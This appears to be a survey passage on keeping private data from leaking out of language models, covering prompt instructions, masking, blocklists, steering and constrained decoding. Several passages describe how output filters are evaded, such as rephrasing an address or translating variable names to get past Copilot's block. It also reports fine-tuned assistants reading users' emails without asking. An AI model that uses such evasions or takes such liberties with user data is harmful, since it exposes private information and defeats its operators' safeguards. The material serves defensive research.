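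Later fine-tuning can undo a model's judgement about what to disclose. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on 3,000 synthetic requests to an office assistant. In one version of the data, the assistant looked through emails and files whenever they seemed useful, while in the other it asked the user first. The assistant solved the tasks equally well in both versions, and neither contained an explicit privacy violation.

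The models' accuracy on PrivacyLens fell by an average of 70% relative to its starting value after training on the first version, but by less than 1.5% after training on the second. The models trained on the first version had apparently learned that using available information is helpful, and applied this to situations where it should have stayed private.

Training on ordinary datasets also reduced accuracy, but by less. Accuracy fell by 20% to 24% after training on empathetic conversations, 17% to 19% after customer support, and only 1.7% after school mathematics. Scores on a test of harmful requests changed by at most 2% after the empathetic and customer-support training. A developer who fine-tunes an assistant to be warmer or more proactive therefore needs to retest contextual privacy, even if the usual safety scores have not changed.

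## Protecting private information during generation

Training often leaves private data in the weights, and an assistant may need private details to do its task. Operators therefore also have to prevent disclosure while the model is generating text. Simple measures can nearly eliminate replies that state a secret outright, but they do much less against replies that reveal it in other words. Some controls can also leak the data that developers used to build them.

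### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest measure to apply is an instruction telling the assistant not to disclose more than the recipient needs. The operator has to describe what to protect but doesn't have to list any secrets.

In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on five current models. Each test gave the assistant a memory of an invented user, with 27 ordinary statements and three records pointing to one sensitive fact about the user's health, religion or finances. The assistant then answered a routine message that didn't require that fact, such as a question about a hotel booking. A second model played the recipient, read only the message and the reply, and made three guesses about the user.

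| Model | Fact stated outright | Fact inferred by the recipient | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3% → 0.0% | 40.8% → 25.2% | 95.1% → 94.8% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 5.1% → 0.9% | 26.1% → 16.2% | 90.9% → 90.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 3.7% → 0.0% | 19.4% → 16.3% | 92.0% → 91.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0% → 2.9% | 55.7% → 27.4% | 97.5% → 96.2% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 55.2% → 14.7% | 61.3% → 37.4% | 97.1% → 94.8% |

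The arrows show the change from an ordinary prompt to one with a privacy instruction. A test counts as a leak if any of five replies leaks, so the rates for a single reply are lower. The inference figures exclude cases where the recipient would have guessed the fact even without the sensitive records in memory.

The instruction prevented most outright statements of sensitive information and only slightly reduced task completion. It was less effective at preventing others from inferring that information, because the models used the sensitive records to be helpful. For a user with diabetes, an assistant might ask the hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. Asking only whether the room has a refrigerator would meet the same need without revealing the condition.

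An instruction may do almost nothing to protect memorised information. In Cai and colleagues' test with email addresses, a system prompt reduced the number of correct addresses only from 58 to 57.

Models that reason before they answer can also ignore the instruction in their reasoning. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) addresses this with Staged Decoding, which combines two LoRA adapters (small trained additions to the weights) to make a model follow instructions in both its reasoning and its answer. Leakage fell significantly in 11 of 12 settings. The exception was a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on a test with passwords. Unlike prompting alone, this method requires training.

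### Detecting and masking personal data

A masking program checks the reply after the model has written it:

1. Fixed patterns find strings with a regular form, such as email addresses and card numbers.
2. A trained classifier looks for names, places and other details that have no fixed form.
3. The program replaces each match with a label such as "[email address]", or blocks the reply.

The operator has to choose the kinds of data to mask but doesn't need to know the individual secrets. If users see the reply as the model writes it, the program has to hold back a few words at a time, because it can't recognise a partial email address.

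A detector, like the question used in suffix steering, can hardly distinguish private addresses from public ones. A list of permitted addresses helps with the company's own details, but it doesn't help a user who wants to copy a friend's address into an invitation.

A detector can easily mask more harmless replies than it prevents leaks. Suppose 200 of 10,000 replies contain a private address. A detector that catches 95% of these and wrongly masks 3% of the other replies would stop 190 leaks, miss 10 and damage 294 harmless replies. An operator should therefore measure both error rates on real replies from the service.

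Huang and colleagues' results also indicate how much even a perfect word filter would miss. They counted a fact as stated outright if the reply contained a term from a fixed list, such as "diabetic" or "T1D". With the privacy instruction, GPT-6.1-Sol's replies contained almost none of these terms, so a filter with the same list would have had almost nothing to remove. Yet the recipient still inferred the fact in 25.2% of cases. The list was also narrow. A reply that mentions carrying insulin on a flight contains no listed term, although most readers would infer diabetes from it.

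### Blocking known strings

An operator who knows the exact text to protect can prevent the model from completing it. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) tested this approach in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. Before the model outputs a token, their method, MemFree, checks whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence from the training data. If so, MemFree sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks another.

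Searching the training data at every step would take too long, so MemFree uses a Bloom filter. This compact data structure never misses a sequence stored in it, but occasionally reports one that isn't there. For the Pile, a training dataset of about 800 GB, the filter took up 1.6 GB when it stored only repeated sequences and 40.5 GB when it stored all of them.

In tests on GPT-Neo models with up to 6 billion parameters, MemFree made the output less similar to the training text at every model size, but some replies remained close copies. When the filter blocked a token, the models substituted a different punctuation mark, a misspelling or "&" for "and", then continued copying. Many of the close copies were lists of numbers, which suggests that the filter may protect phone and account numbers poorly.

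Two of the filter's settings also suit long passages better than personal data. The tested filter stored only sequences that occurred at least ten times, so it would not contain an address that appeared once. It checked sequences of ten tokens, and many addresses are shorter, so the model could disclose a seven-token address if the surrounding words differed from those in the training text. Checking shorter sequences would catch the address but also block many common phrases.

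An operator can instead block a specific address. Suppose the secret is the invented address maria.keller@example.org. If the program blocks only the last token, the user still sees "maria.keller@example." and can guess the rest. The operator therefore forbids "@" after "maria.keller". Without the block, the model gives "@" a probability of 0.97, the word "at" 0.02 and all other tokens 0.01. With "@" removed, the probability of "at" rises to 0.02/0.03, or 67%. The model will then probably write "maria.keller at example dot org", which contains no forbidden string but still reveals the address.

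The operator can add this spelling to the list, but the model could still use capital letters or extra spaces, or describe the address as Maria's first name, a dot and her surname at the usual domain. Users can also ask for a different form. GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant, had an option to block suggestions that matched public code. Ippolito and colleagues got around it by translating the variable names in their prompt into French, and Copilot then reproduced a well-known function with French names.

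### How much exact matching misses

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) followed up this work in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. They calculated how likely a model is to produce a close copy of the original, adding up the probabilities of all continuations that differ from it by at most a few tokens.

Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% probability of continuing one passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly. Two slightly altered versions of the continuation had probabilities of 14.8% and 6.7%. If a filter rejected the exact continuation and the model tried again until it produced something else, the probability of getting one of these close copies would be 21.5/85.7, or about 25%.

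A passage has too many possible close copies to check each one, and estimating the risk reliably by random sampling can take about 100,000 replies per passage. Cooper and colleagues use a form of beam search, which extends only the most probable partial continuations at each step. This gives a lower bound on the risk and takes about as much computation as sampling 20 replies. They counted a passage as extractable if the probability of copying it was at least 0.1%. On Wikipedia text, 2.57% of passages were extractable from OLMo 2 32B as close copies, compared with 1.42% as exact copies. Some passages had no measurable risk of exact copying but a more than 85% chance of close copying.

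These rates come from books and encyclopedia articles and don't carry over directly to personal data. A phone number with one wrong digit is a close copy but reaches somebody else, while a number with different spacing is just as useful as the original. Counting changed tokens doesn't separate these cases, so a leakage test should remove spaces and punctuation before comparing the digits.

### The list of secrets is itself sensitive

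A block list puts the information that the operator wants to protect in one place, so anyone who obtains the list has all of it. The program also needs access to the list at every token.

Storing only hashes, which are fixed-length codes calculated from the strings, gives little protection for short secrets. There are 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and a computer that checks a billion per second can try them all in ten seconds. Someone with a copy of a Bloom filter can test candidates in the same way. Including a secret key in the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

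The filter's behaviour can also give information away. If a model completes any invented address but always breaks off at Maria's, the user learns that hers is on the list. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a related problem with training-data filters, which may remove one record only when certain others are present. An attacker can use this to find out whether a particular record was in the dataset. An output filter reveals less if it treats all private addresses alike, whether or not they are on the list, but it then blocks more replies unnecessarily.

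### Controlled decoding with a privacy scorer

A privacy scorer would work like a prefix scorer for toxicity, except that people or a stronger model would label which of its training replies leak private information. Developers would need examples of the kinds of leak they expect, but not the secrets themselves.

Scoring text for privacy leaks is harder than scoring it for toxicity, because the text alone doesn't show whether the person reading about Kate's appointment is her doctor or a colleague. The scorer's input must therefore include who is asking and whom the information is about. Its training examples must include the same sentence labeled as acceptable for one reader and as a leak for another.

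The scorer also gets less warning of a leak than of toxic text. A reply that begins "People who disagree with you are" is already likely to become toxic, but there are still several words in which to redirect it. "You can reach her at" may lead to an office number or a home number. If the two share their first six digits, the scorer must identify the wrong one at the seventh, and a single mistake there can disclose the number. In a paraphrase, private information may instead be spread across several details. Mentions of a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator may each be harmless, so the scorer has to detect what they reveal together.

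Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Aware Decoding*, avoid the need for a trained scorer or a list of secrets. Their method, PAD, protects documents that a system retrieves and places in the model's context, such as medical records. At each step it changes the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities:

1. PAD scales down the logits if their overall size exceeds a limit C, so that a change of documents can shift them by at most 2C.
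2. It checks whether the model is confident, meaning that the top token has a high probability and a clear lead over the second.
3. If so, it adds a small amount of random noise to the logits. Otherwise it adds more, depending on how uncertain the model is and how early in the reply the token comes.

Wang and colleagues report substantially less leakage with little loss of quality in tests of two open models on two collections of medical conversations and the Enron emails. The method is based on their view that attacks succeed most often where the model is uncertain. But a model that copies a phone number from a document is often nearly certain of each digit, so the method adds the least noise to those tokens.

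Even equal noise would have little effect on such tokens. Suppose the program adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every logit and then picks the highest. If the top token leads the second by 1, the noise reverses their order 24% of the time. If it leads by 5 (a probability of about 99% when there are only two candidates), the order reverses about once in 5,000 cases. PAD may still prevent the leak by changing the reply before the number begins, but it can't be relied on to interrupt copying when the model gives each next token a high probability.

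PAD also reports a differential privacy budget ε for each reply, covering only the tokens that received extra noise. Because the amount of noise depends on the private documents, Wang and colleagues describe ε as an account of the noise used, not a worst-case guarantee. It is not comparable with the ε of a model trained with DP-SGD.

### Steering internal states

Steering doesn't need a list of secrets at the time of use, but developers need test secrets to find a suitable direction, along with access to the model's internal states. *The Model's Tell* (2026) describes one way to find it:

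1. Developers put protected text in the model's context and run prompts that try to extract it.
2. For each reply, they calculate the share of the protected text that it reproduces in the original order.
3. They place replies with a share of at least 0.5 in the leaking group and the rest in the other.
4. They contrast the model's internal states for the two groups to obtain a direction related to leakage, and use it to steer one layer.

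Both groups consist of attacks, so the direction doesn't simply distinguish hostile prompts from ordinary ones. As the paper acknowledges, it may still reflect some other difference between the groups. The measure can also miss paraphrases. A reply that reveals everything in new words could score below 0.5 and end up in the non-leaking group, so steering towards that group might encourage paraphrased leaks.

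*SALT* (2025) uses steering without extra training to reduce leakage in a model's reasoning. Leakage was concentrated in the last fifth of the layers, which fits Cai and colleagues' finding that suffix steering for privacy mainly changed the final layers. If these layers mostly control the wording of the output, steering them may suppress a name or an address without affecting the information stored in the model or what its output implies. Suffix steering produced the most striking measured result, reducing the number of correct email addresses from 58 to none, but it probably stopped the model from giving any addresses at all.

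### When the control leaks its own data

A steering vector or a reward model can itself contain private information. A hospital might build a steering vector from patient records, or train a reward model on its doctors' judgements of sample replies. Someone who questions the finished system may then be able to tell whose records went into it. Several methods add noise to prevent this:

| Method | What receives the noise | Whose data it protects | When it uses up the privacy budget |
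|---|---|---|---|
| PSA | The steering vector | People in the examples behind the vector | Once, when the developer builds the vector |
| PrivSV | A compressed form of the vector | The owner of the vector | Before the vector leaves the owner |
| PrivBoN | The reward model's scores | People in the reward model's training data | With every reply |

None of these methods stops a model from revealing what it memorised or what is in its current context. A model that recites Maria's address will probably still do so after a developer adds PSA, unless the steering happens to discourage it.

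Goel, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *PSA*, protect the pairs of good and bad replies from which developers calculate a steering vector. For each pair, the program takes the difference between the model's internal states. It then limits the length of each difference and rescales it to at most 1, so replacing one of n pairs can move the average by at most 2/n. Finally, it adds random noise to the average with a standard deviation of

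σ = 2 × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (n × ε)

Here ε is the privacy budget for one layer. With 1,000 pairs, σ = 0.02 and δ = 0.0002, ε is 0.42. Steering five layers uses five times as much, or about 2. The developer uses this budget only once, and the system can then answer any number of questions without weakening the guarantee.

The researchers measured how often Llama-2-7B chose the intended answer to multiple-choice questions about its behaviour. The total ε is in brackets, with the values for the stronger noise calculated from the formula:

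| Noise (σ) | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Corrigibility (accepting correction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 68.1% (2.0) | 84.9% (2.0) | 88.4% (6.6) |
| 0.04 | 66.4% (1.0) | 83.6% (1.0) | 86.0% (3.3) |
| 0.08 | 60.3% (0.5) | 80.1% (0.5) | 81.4% (1.7) |

Corrigibility has a higher ε because only 290 examples were available. A separate test compared results with and without noise across seven behaviours and four limits on the length of the differences. The lowest noise level reduced scores by at most 2.8 percentage points. Stronger noise did more damage. With σ = 0.06, a model prompted for the capital of France generated a list of further questions about France.

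Goel and colleagues also tried to detect which of two invented words they had hidden in the examples. On Llama-2, the attack had error rates of 4% and 1.8% against an ordinary steering vector, which shows that an unprotected vector can reveal what is in its examples. Against PSA, the error rates were 10% and 19%. They convert the PSA results into an empirical ε of 0.6, well below the guaranteed 2.0, but their formula actually gives about 2.1, so the test doesn't show that the protection on Llama-2 is better than the guarantee.

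### Protecting the vector itself

PSA works only for vectors that developers calculate as an average, not for those they train. *PrivSV* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, AAAI 2026) can protect either kind. The data owner compresses the vector from more than 20,000 numbers to 64, adds noise and expands it again. Compressing the vector first reduces the total noise, which grows with the number of dimensions. The owner then blends the result with a reference vector made from invented examples.

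The results for a budget of ε = 2 vary widely:

| Behaviour and model | No steering | PSA | PrivSV | PrivSV without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Mistral-7B | 70.1% | 47.7% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Refusal, Qwen2.5-7B | 89.2% | 62.3% | 94.0% | 90.0% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4% | 35.8% | 96.4% | 98.0% |
| Sycophancy, Mistral-7B | 70.3% | 63.5% | 55.6% | 75.6% |

PrivSV usually did much better than PSA, but on sycophancy it made Mistral less accurate than it was without steering. On hallucination with Qwen, PrivSV without noise reached 98.0%, compared with 32.8% for ordinary steering without privacy protection, so its advantage doesn't come only from handling noise better. Most of this gain seems to come from training PrivSV's compressor with feedback from a labelled task.

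The two methods also define ε differently. PrivSV uses a metric form of differential privacy, in which the limit on how much the output can reveal depends on the distance d between two vectors:

Pr(output | vector A) ≤ e^(ε × d) × Pr(output | vector B)

With ε = 2, the probabilities for two vectors at a distance of 0.1 can differ by a factor of at most 1.2, but at a distance of 3 the factor can reach 403. Very different vectors therefore remain easier to tell apart than similar ones, and ε = 2 doesn't provide the same protection as it does for PSA.

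### Adding noise to best-of-K

Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, protect the human preferences behind a reward model. Their method PrivBoN works like best-of-K, but adds random noise to each reply's score before selecting the highest. With noise from a Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, this is equivalent to choosing each reply with a probability proportional to

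exp(score / σ), where σ = 2Δ / ε

Δ is the most that one person's data could change any score. The selection rule here is the same as in soft best-of-n, which Khalaf and colleagues used against reward hacking. The noise can therefore both protect the preference data and make the system less likely to choose a reply that the reward model has overrated.

Jain and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, privacy requires no extra noise when ε is above a threshold, because the selection already needs that much. In their example, with Δ = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.8. The threshold depends on how well the base model covers good replies, which developers usually don't know. Their second method, PrivITP, therefore has separate settings for privacy and reward hacking. It considers replies one at a time and accepts or rejects each by comparing its noisy score with a noisy threshold.

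The tests used questions in mathematics and chemistry, with Phi-3-Mini as the base model and 4,096 candidate replies per question. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, ordinary best-of-K with the weakest reward model, Oasst, reduced accuracy by 5.2% compared with the base model, while PrivBoN raised it by 0.3% and PrivITP by 0.8%. With a better reward model, ordinary best-of-K raised accuracy by 7.6%, PrivBoN by 6.9%, and PrivITP by 7.5%. These comparisons use a fixed amount of noise, so they don't establish how accurate the methods are at a particular ε.

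A developer must know Δ to calculate the privacy guarantee that the noise provides, but Δ is difficult to determine for a neural network. If scores range from 0 to 5 and nothing else is known, Δ could be as large as 5. A privacy budget of ε = 1 would then require σ = 10, and a reply scoring 5 would be only 1.65 times as likely to be chosen as one scoring 0.

Each reply also uses part of the privacy budget. Under the simplest accounting, 1,000 replies at ε = 0.8 each add up to ε = 800. PrivITP uses less of the budget when it accepts a reply early, which let it answer about three times as many questions in one test. But the total budget in that test was ε = 50, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, too much for a useful formal guarantee. PSA incurs its privacy loss only once, so the total is easier to keep within a meaningful limit for a service that answers many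 questions.

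## Meeting several requirements at once

Developers usually want a model to be useful without producing toxic output or leaking private information, but a control for one requirement can make another harder to meet. When a filter removes toxic replies, the remaining replies become more probable, including those that leak private data. It is therefore better to limit toxicity and leakage together, then look for the most useful replies within both limits. Several methods do this, but each relies on a scorer or a list that may be wrong, and some limit only the average toxicity or leakage over many replies.

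### An example with four replies

Suppose a user complains that Maria hasn't answered a message and asks how to reach her. The base model has only four possible replies, and two filters that never make mistakes remove the toxic one and the leaking one:

| Reply | Base model | Toxicity filter | Leak filter | Both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: gives Maria's private address | 50% | 71% | – | – |
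| B: insults Maria | 30% | – | 60% | – |
| C: offers to pass on a message | 15% | 21% | 30% | 75% |
| D: refuses to help | 5% | 7% | 10% | 25% |
| KL divergence from the base model | 0 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.61 |

The toxicity filter raises leakage from 50% to 71%, and the leak filter raises toxicity from 30% to 60%. Using both filters removes both problems but raises refusals from 5% to 25%.

The KL divergence of a perfect filter from the base model is −log S, where S is the share of the base model's probability that the filter keeps. The toxicity filter keeps 0.70, the leak filter keeps 0.50, and the two together keep 0.20. Their joint divergence is 1.61, which is higher than the sum of their separate divergences, 1.05. If toxicity and leakage were independent, the two filters would keep 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35 and the divergences would add up exactly. The filters keep less in this example because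 no reply has both faults. If most toxic replies also leaked, the joint divergence would be lower than the sum. A developer can find out which case applies by counting how often both faults occur in the same reply.

### The price of a limit

A developer may accept a few violations in return for staying closer to the base model. Let u(y) be the usefulness of reply y, t(y) its toxicity and ℓ(y) its leakage, and let T and L be the limits. The task is to find reply probabilities π that maximise

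average of u − β × KL(π ‖ p)

subject to

average of t ≤ T and average of ℓ ≤ L

Here p is the base model, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty, as in RLHF. The standard approach moves the limits into the objective and gives each one a multiplier λ, which is zero or positive. The result is called the Lagrangian:

average of u − β × KL(π ‖ p) − λₜ × (average of t − T) − λₗ × (average of ℓ − L)

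Since T and L are constants, this is the RLHF objective with u − λₜt − λₗℓ as the reward. Its solution has the same form as before:

π(y) ∝ p(y) × exp((u(y) − λₜt(y) − λₗℓ(y)) / β)

The multipliers must then be just large enough for both limits to hold. If the model meets a limit with room to spare, the multiplier for that limit is zero. Otherwise, the multiplier measures how much the objective would improve if the developer loosened the limit slightly.

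If both limits in the example are 5%, the four replies are equally useful and β = 1, the solution gives A and B a probability of 5% each, C 67.5% and D 22.5%. The KL divergence is 1.15. The multipliers are 3.81 for leakage and 3.30 for toxicity, so raising the leakage limit by one percentage point would reduce the KL divergence by about 0.04, and raising the toxicity limit by the same amount would reduce it by about 0.03.

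### Fixed weights and limits

In many methods, the developer chooses the multipliers directly, as fixed weights, instead of setting limits. Weights that are large enough when used alone can be too small when used together. In the example, a weight of 2.94 on leakage reduces leakage to 5% when toxicity is not controlled, and a weight of 2.10 on toxicity reduces toxicity to 5% when leakage is not controlled. With both weights, leakage is 10% and toxicity is 14%. This happens because the developer tuned each weight while the other faulty reply still held much of the probability, which is no longer true once both replies are penalised.

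A fixed weight also has different effects on different prompts. A weight of 3.81 reduces the leakage rate from 90% to 17% on one prompt and from 2% to 0.05% on another, although the base model already met the 5% limit on the second. A method that sets a limit for each prompt would raise the weight to 5.14 for the first prompt and lower it to zero for the second.

If each prompt has a 5% limit on leaks, one reply in 20 can still disclose a person's address. If the limit applies only to the average over all requests, the leaks can be concentrated on a few people. Out of 10,000 requests, 9,500 could leak nothing while all 500 requests about Maria disclose her address. An average limit may be acceptable for mild rudeness, but it gives little protection to a person whose medical history is leaked.

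A method based on finite multipliers can approach a per-reply limit but never guarantee it, because A and B always keep some probability.

### When no reply qualifies

A system sometimes can't fulfil a request without breaking a per-reply limit. For example, a user may ask for a word-for-word transcript of a meeting in which someone insulted a colleague and mentioned Kate's health. Every faithful transcript breaks at least one limit, so the system has to edit the transcript or refuse.

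More often, an acceptable reply exists but the program doesn't find it. Acceptable replies make up 20% of the probability in the four-reply example, so a program that draws four drafts finds none of them 41% of the time. With 16 drafts, this happens 3% of the time. The developer must decide in advance what the program does when no draft is acceptable, because a program that returns the least bad draft can't enforce a limit on each reply. A fixed refusal is safer, but it needs to count as a refusal in the tests.

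A filter that acts on one token at a time can leave the model with no acceptable way to continue, even when a good reply was available at the start. Suppose A and B both begin with "Maria", while C and D begin with "I". The word "Maria" is harmless, so a filter that checks only the text so far allows it. The model can then only disclose the address or insult her, and the filter blocks both. In this example, the model is left without an allowed continuation 80% of the time.

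Value-filtered decoding looks ahead, but it can fail in the same way if the developer uses a separate scorer for each requirement. After "Maria", the probability of a reply without a leak is 37.5% and the probability of a non-toxic reply is 62.5%. With a threshold of 0.3, the word would pass both scorers, even though the probability of a reply that meets both requirements is zero. To avoid this, the developer can use one scorer that predicts whether the finished reply will meet both requirements, or let the program go back and try a different beginning.

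### Learning the multipliers in training

Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, applies the constrained formulation to training. It separates the reward for helpfulness from the cost of harm, as Banerjee and colleagues describe it, and trains the model to increase the one while limiting the other. Methods of this kind usually adjust the multiplier as training proceeds:

new λ = max(0, old λ + step size × (measured cost − limit))

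If 12% of the model's replies leak private information and the limit is 5%, the multiplier rises and training puts more emphasis on preventing leaks. Once leakage falls below 5%, the multiplier falls and training shifts back toward helpfulness. The developer doesn't have to guess how much weight to give privacy, and the model needs no extra computation when it answers users.

The limit applies to the average cost on the training prompts. Users who send riskier prompts may see more violations, and a developer who wants a stricter limit has to retrain the model. A single cost for all kinds of harm would let a model offset more leaks with fewer insults, so toxicity and leakage each need their own cost and multiplier.

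### Calculating the multipliers at each token

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) moves the same calculation to generation time. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one main quality and requires the others only to reach a minimum level, a strategy the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. For each token, it takes 10 candidates and estimates how well the finished reply would score on each quality if that candidate were chosen. It then calculates a multiplier for each minimum and reweights the candidates with the exponential rule.

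The researchers chose the limit for harmlessness by comparing a reward model's scores with GPT-4's classifications. The scores ranged from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 classified over 90% of the replies scoring at least −12 as harmless. A reply can therefore meet the limit and still be harmful.

The comparison method was MOD, which combines several objectives with adjustable weights during decoding. On prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, SITAlign's rate of wins and ties for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than MOD's, while MOD did better on harmlessness. This is to be expected, because SITAlign stops improving harmlessness once it reaches the limit. Whether its result is better depends on whether the limit was strict enough. This one was lenient, since GPT-4 had to rate the replies at least as harmless as the baseline's in only half of the comparisons.

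SITAlign cannot guarantee that it meets even an average limit. Finding the exact multipliers at every token would take too long, so SITAlign uses a quadratic approximation around zero, which can be far off when a limit requires a large change. In the four-reply example with a 5% limit on leakage alone, a standard approximation of this kind gives a multiplier of 1.8 instead of 2.94, and 14% of replies still leak. The paper proves bounds on the Lagrangian, which combines usefulness and violations in one number, so a limit may be broken even when the error in that number is small. The formulas allow several limits, but each experiment used only one.

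### A safety budget for each reply

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, set a limit for every reply. Their method, InferenceGuard, gives each reply a safety budget, from which it deducts the cost of harmful text as the model writes. With a budget of 10, a passage that costs 4 leaves 6, and a later passage that costs 7 puts the reply over its limit. (The full formula also includes a discount factor of 0.999 per step.)

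The method builds on blockwise control:

1. The model writes 128 continuations of 32 tokens each.
2. The program calculates how much of the budget each continuation has left. In one version, a small critic network also predicts whether the budget will last until the end of the reply.
3. Continuations that have exceeded the budget, or probably will, receive a large penalty. The program keeps the best quarter and continues from there.
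4. If no continuation is acceptable, the program draws a second set and avoids the tokens that the failed continuations used at the same positions.

Ji and colleagues considered adding the budget to two methods that choose one token at a time, but found it ineffective. The budget doesn't affect these methods until it runs out, and by then they can't change the tokens already chosen.

The paper proves that the best solution to the budget problem is safe "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. If the penalty for exceeding the budget is infinite, any chance of an unsafe reply makes the average cost infinite. A solution with a finite average cost must therefore give unsafe replies a probability of zero.

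This argument assumes that a safe reply to the prompt exists, that costs are never negative and that the program finds the best solution. The actual program uses a finite penalty, a limited number of drafts and a critic that can be wrong, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The cost model used in the tests also produced negative averages, so its raw scores don't meet the condition on costs.

Ji and colleagues tested the method on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts with Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training:

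| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Replies within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 6.15 | 1.33 | 29.5% |
| Best-of-500, fixed weight of 5 on cost | 6.04 | −1.27 | 52.2% |
| Best-of-500, budget for each reply | 7.78 | 0.42 | 65.7% |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 6.81 | −1.01 | 91.0% |

The two versions of best-of-500 show that a lower average cost doesn't always mean more safe replies. The version with a fixed weight had a much lower average cost than the version with a budget, but fewer of its replies met the limit. The fixed weight kept favouring lower costs even among replies that were already safe, which improved the average without fixing the unsafe ones. But the researchers tried only a few weights, so the comparison doesn't show how well a carefully tuned one would do.

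Best-of-500 with a budget should select an acceptable reply whenever it finds one. It returned an acceptable reply for 65.7% of the prompts, which suggests that none of the 500 drafts was acceptable for the other third or so. InferenceGuard did better because it can abandon a bad beginning and continue from a good one, but 9% of its replies still exceeded the budget.

The researchers also tested Beaver-7B-v3, which its developers had already trained for safety. Without further control, 75.9% of its replies stayed within the budget. InferenceGuard with the critic raised this to 100%. Control during generation did more for the model without safety training than safety training had done for Beaver, and combining the two worked best. The comparison is only rough, because the same cost model guided InferenceGuard and scored the results.

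### Guarantees for exact text

When a requirement concerns exact text, a program can guarantee it without a learned scorer. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, do this with a method called LTLA, which represents the requirement as a finite automaton, a machine that reads the text token by token and moves between a fixed number of states. For a required keyword, the states might be "not yet written" and "written", and the text is acceptable only if the automaton ends in the "written" state.

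LTLA uses a hidden Markov model to look ahead, as TRACE does to estimate toxicity. Before generation starts, LTLA calculates, for every possible position, how likely the rest of the text is to end in an acceptable state. It then multiplies the base model's token probabilities by these values. If no acceptable state can be reached from a position, its value is exactly zero, so LTLA never chooses a token that leads there, even if the hidden Markov model imitates the base model badly.

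A hidden Markov model that imitates the language model poorly still lowers the quality of the text. An ordinary hidden Markov model is not very sensitive to context. In the sentence "they fired the coach after just one", its predictions for the next word hardly change if "employee" replaces "coach". LTLA corrects this by using the language model's internal state to set the hidden Markov model's starting point. In a test where each sentence had to contain certain keywords, LTLA and the ordinary version both met the requirement every time, while FUDGE met it 47% of the time. LTLA's sentences were closer to the reference sentences than the ordinary version's.

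A developer could use the same technique to forbid a known address. Unlike a filter that blocks the last token, the technique would account for the whole address before the model begins to write it. The guarantee would cover only the spellings in the automaton. Yidou-Weng and colleagues tested required keywords, not forbidden addresses.

No automaton can recognise every insult, so for toxicity LTLA uses a simple classifier that adds up a score for each token. The classifier is trained on Perspective scores, and the 100% guarantee does not apply. On GPT-2 large, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.385 to 0.152 and toxicity probability from 25.4% to 1.5%. (The latter figure appears as average toxicity in the paper's main text but as a probability in the full results.) TRACE had already reached 0.163 and 1.6%, so most of the improvement comes from the older method.

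LTLA also seems to do better than PPO (4.4%) and DPO (2.6%) in the same results, but the PPO figure is again the one from 2022, which probably comes from an older version of Perspective. The paper also tests keywords and toxicity separately, so its results don't show how well LTLA meets both requirements in the same text.

### Steering several properties at once

Steering methods can also set limits, but on the model's internal states instead of its text. *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GCAV, which trains a linear probe for each property on about 100 pairs of contrasting prompts. A toxicity probe, for example, estimates the probability that a state will lead to toxic text. GCAV then calculates the smallest change to the state that brings this probability below a limit, and changes nothing if the state already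 meets the limit.

When steering several properties at once, GCAV calculates all the changes together, because steering along one direction can also affect the other probes. Suppose the probes for toxicity and leakage are both at 88%, a log-odds of 2, and the limit for each is 12%, or −2. If the directions were independent, a change of strength 4 against each property would be enough. But if each unit of steering against one property raises the log-odds of the other by 0.5, two changes of strength 4 leave both probes at 0, or 50%. Meeting both limits would then require a strength of 8 in each direction. If the two directions were exactly opposite, no strength would satisfy both limits.

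When toxicity was the only property limited, the best version of GCAV reduced the average toxicity of Llama-2-7b-chat on toxic prompts from 0.181 to 0.088, but perplexity rose from 13.7 to 21.3. The test of controlling several properties at once covered sentiment, formality and topic, so it does not show whether GCAV can control toxicity and privacy together. A probe reading is only a prediction, so a model state that meets the limit can still produce a reply that is toxic or leaks private information.

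ProSocialAlign, the method that subtracts a harm vector from the weights, deals with conflicts during training. Banerjee and colleagues train one reward model to score five qualities: sensitivity, empathy, being non-judgemental, truthfulness and helpfulness. Each quality has its own gradient, the direction in which the weights should move to improve it. If two gradients point in partly opposite directions, the program removes from each the part that works against the other:

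new g₁ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) × g₂, if g₁ · g₂ is negative

If g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1), their plain average is (0, 0.5), which improves the second quality but does nothing for the first. After the correction, the gradients are (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and their average is (0.25, 0.75). A small step in this direction improves both qualities.

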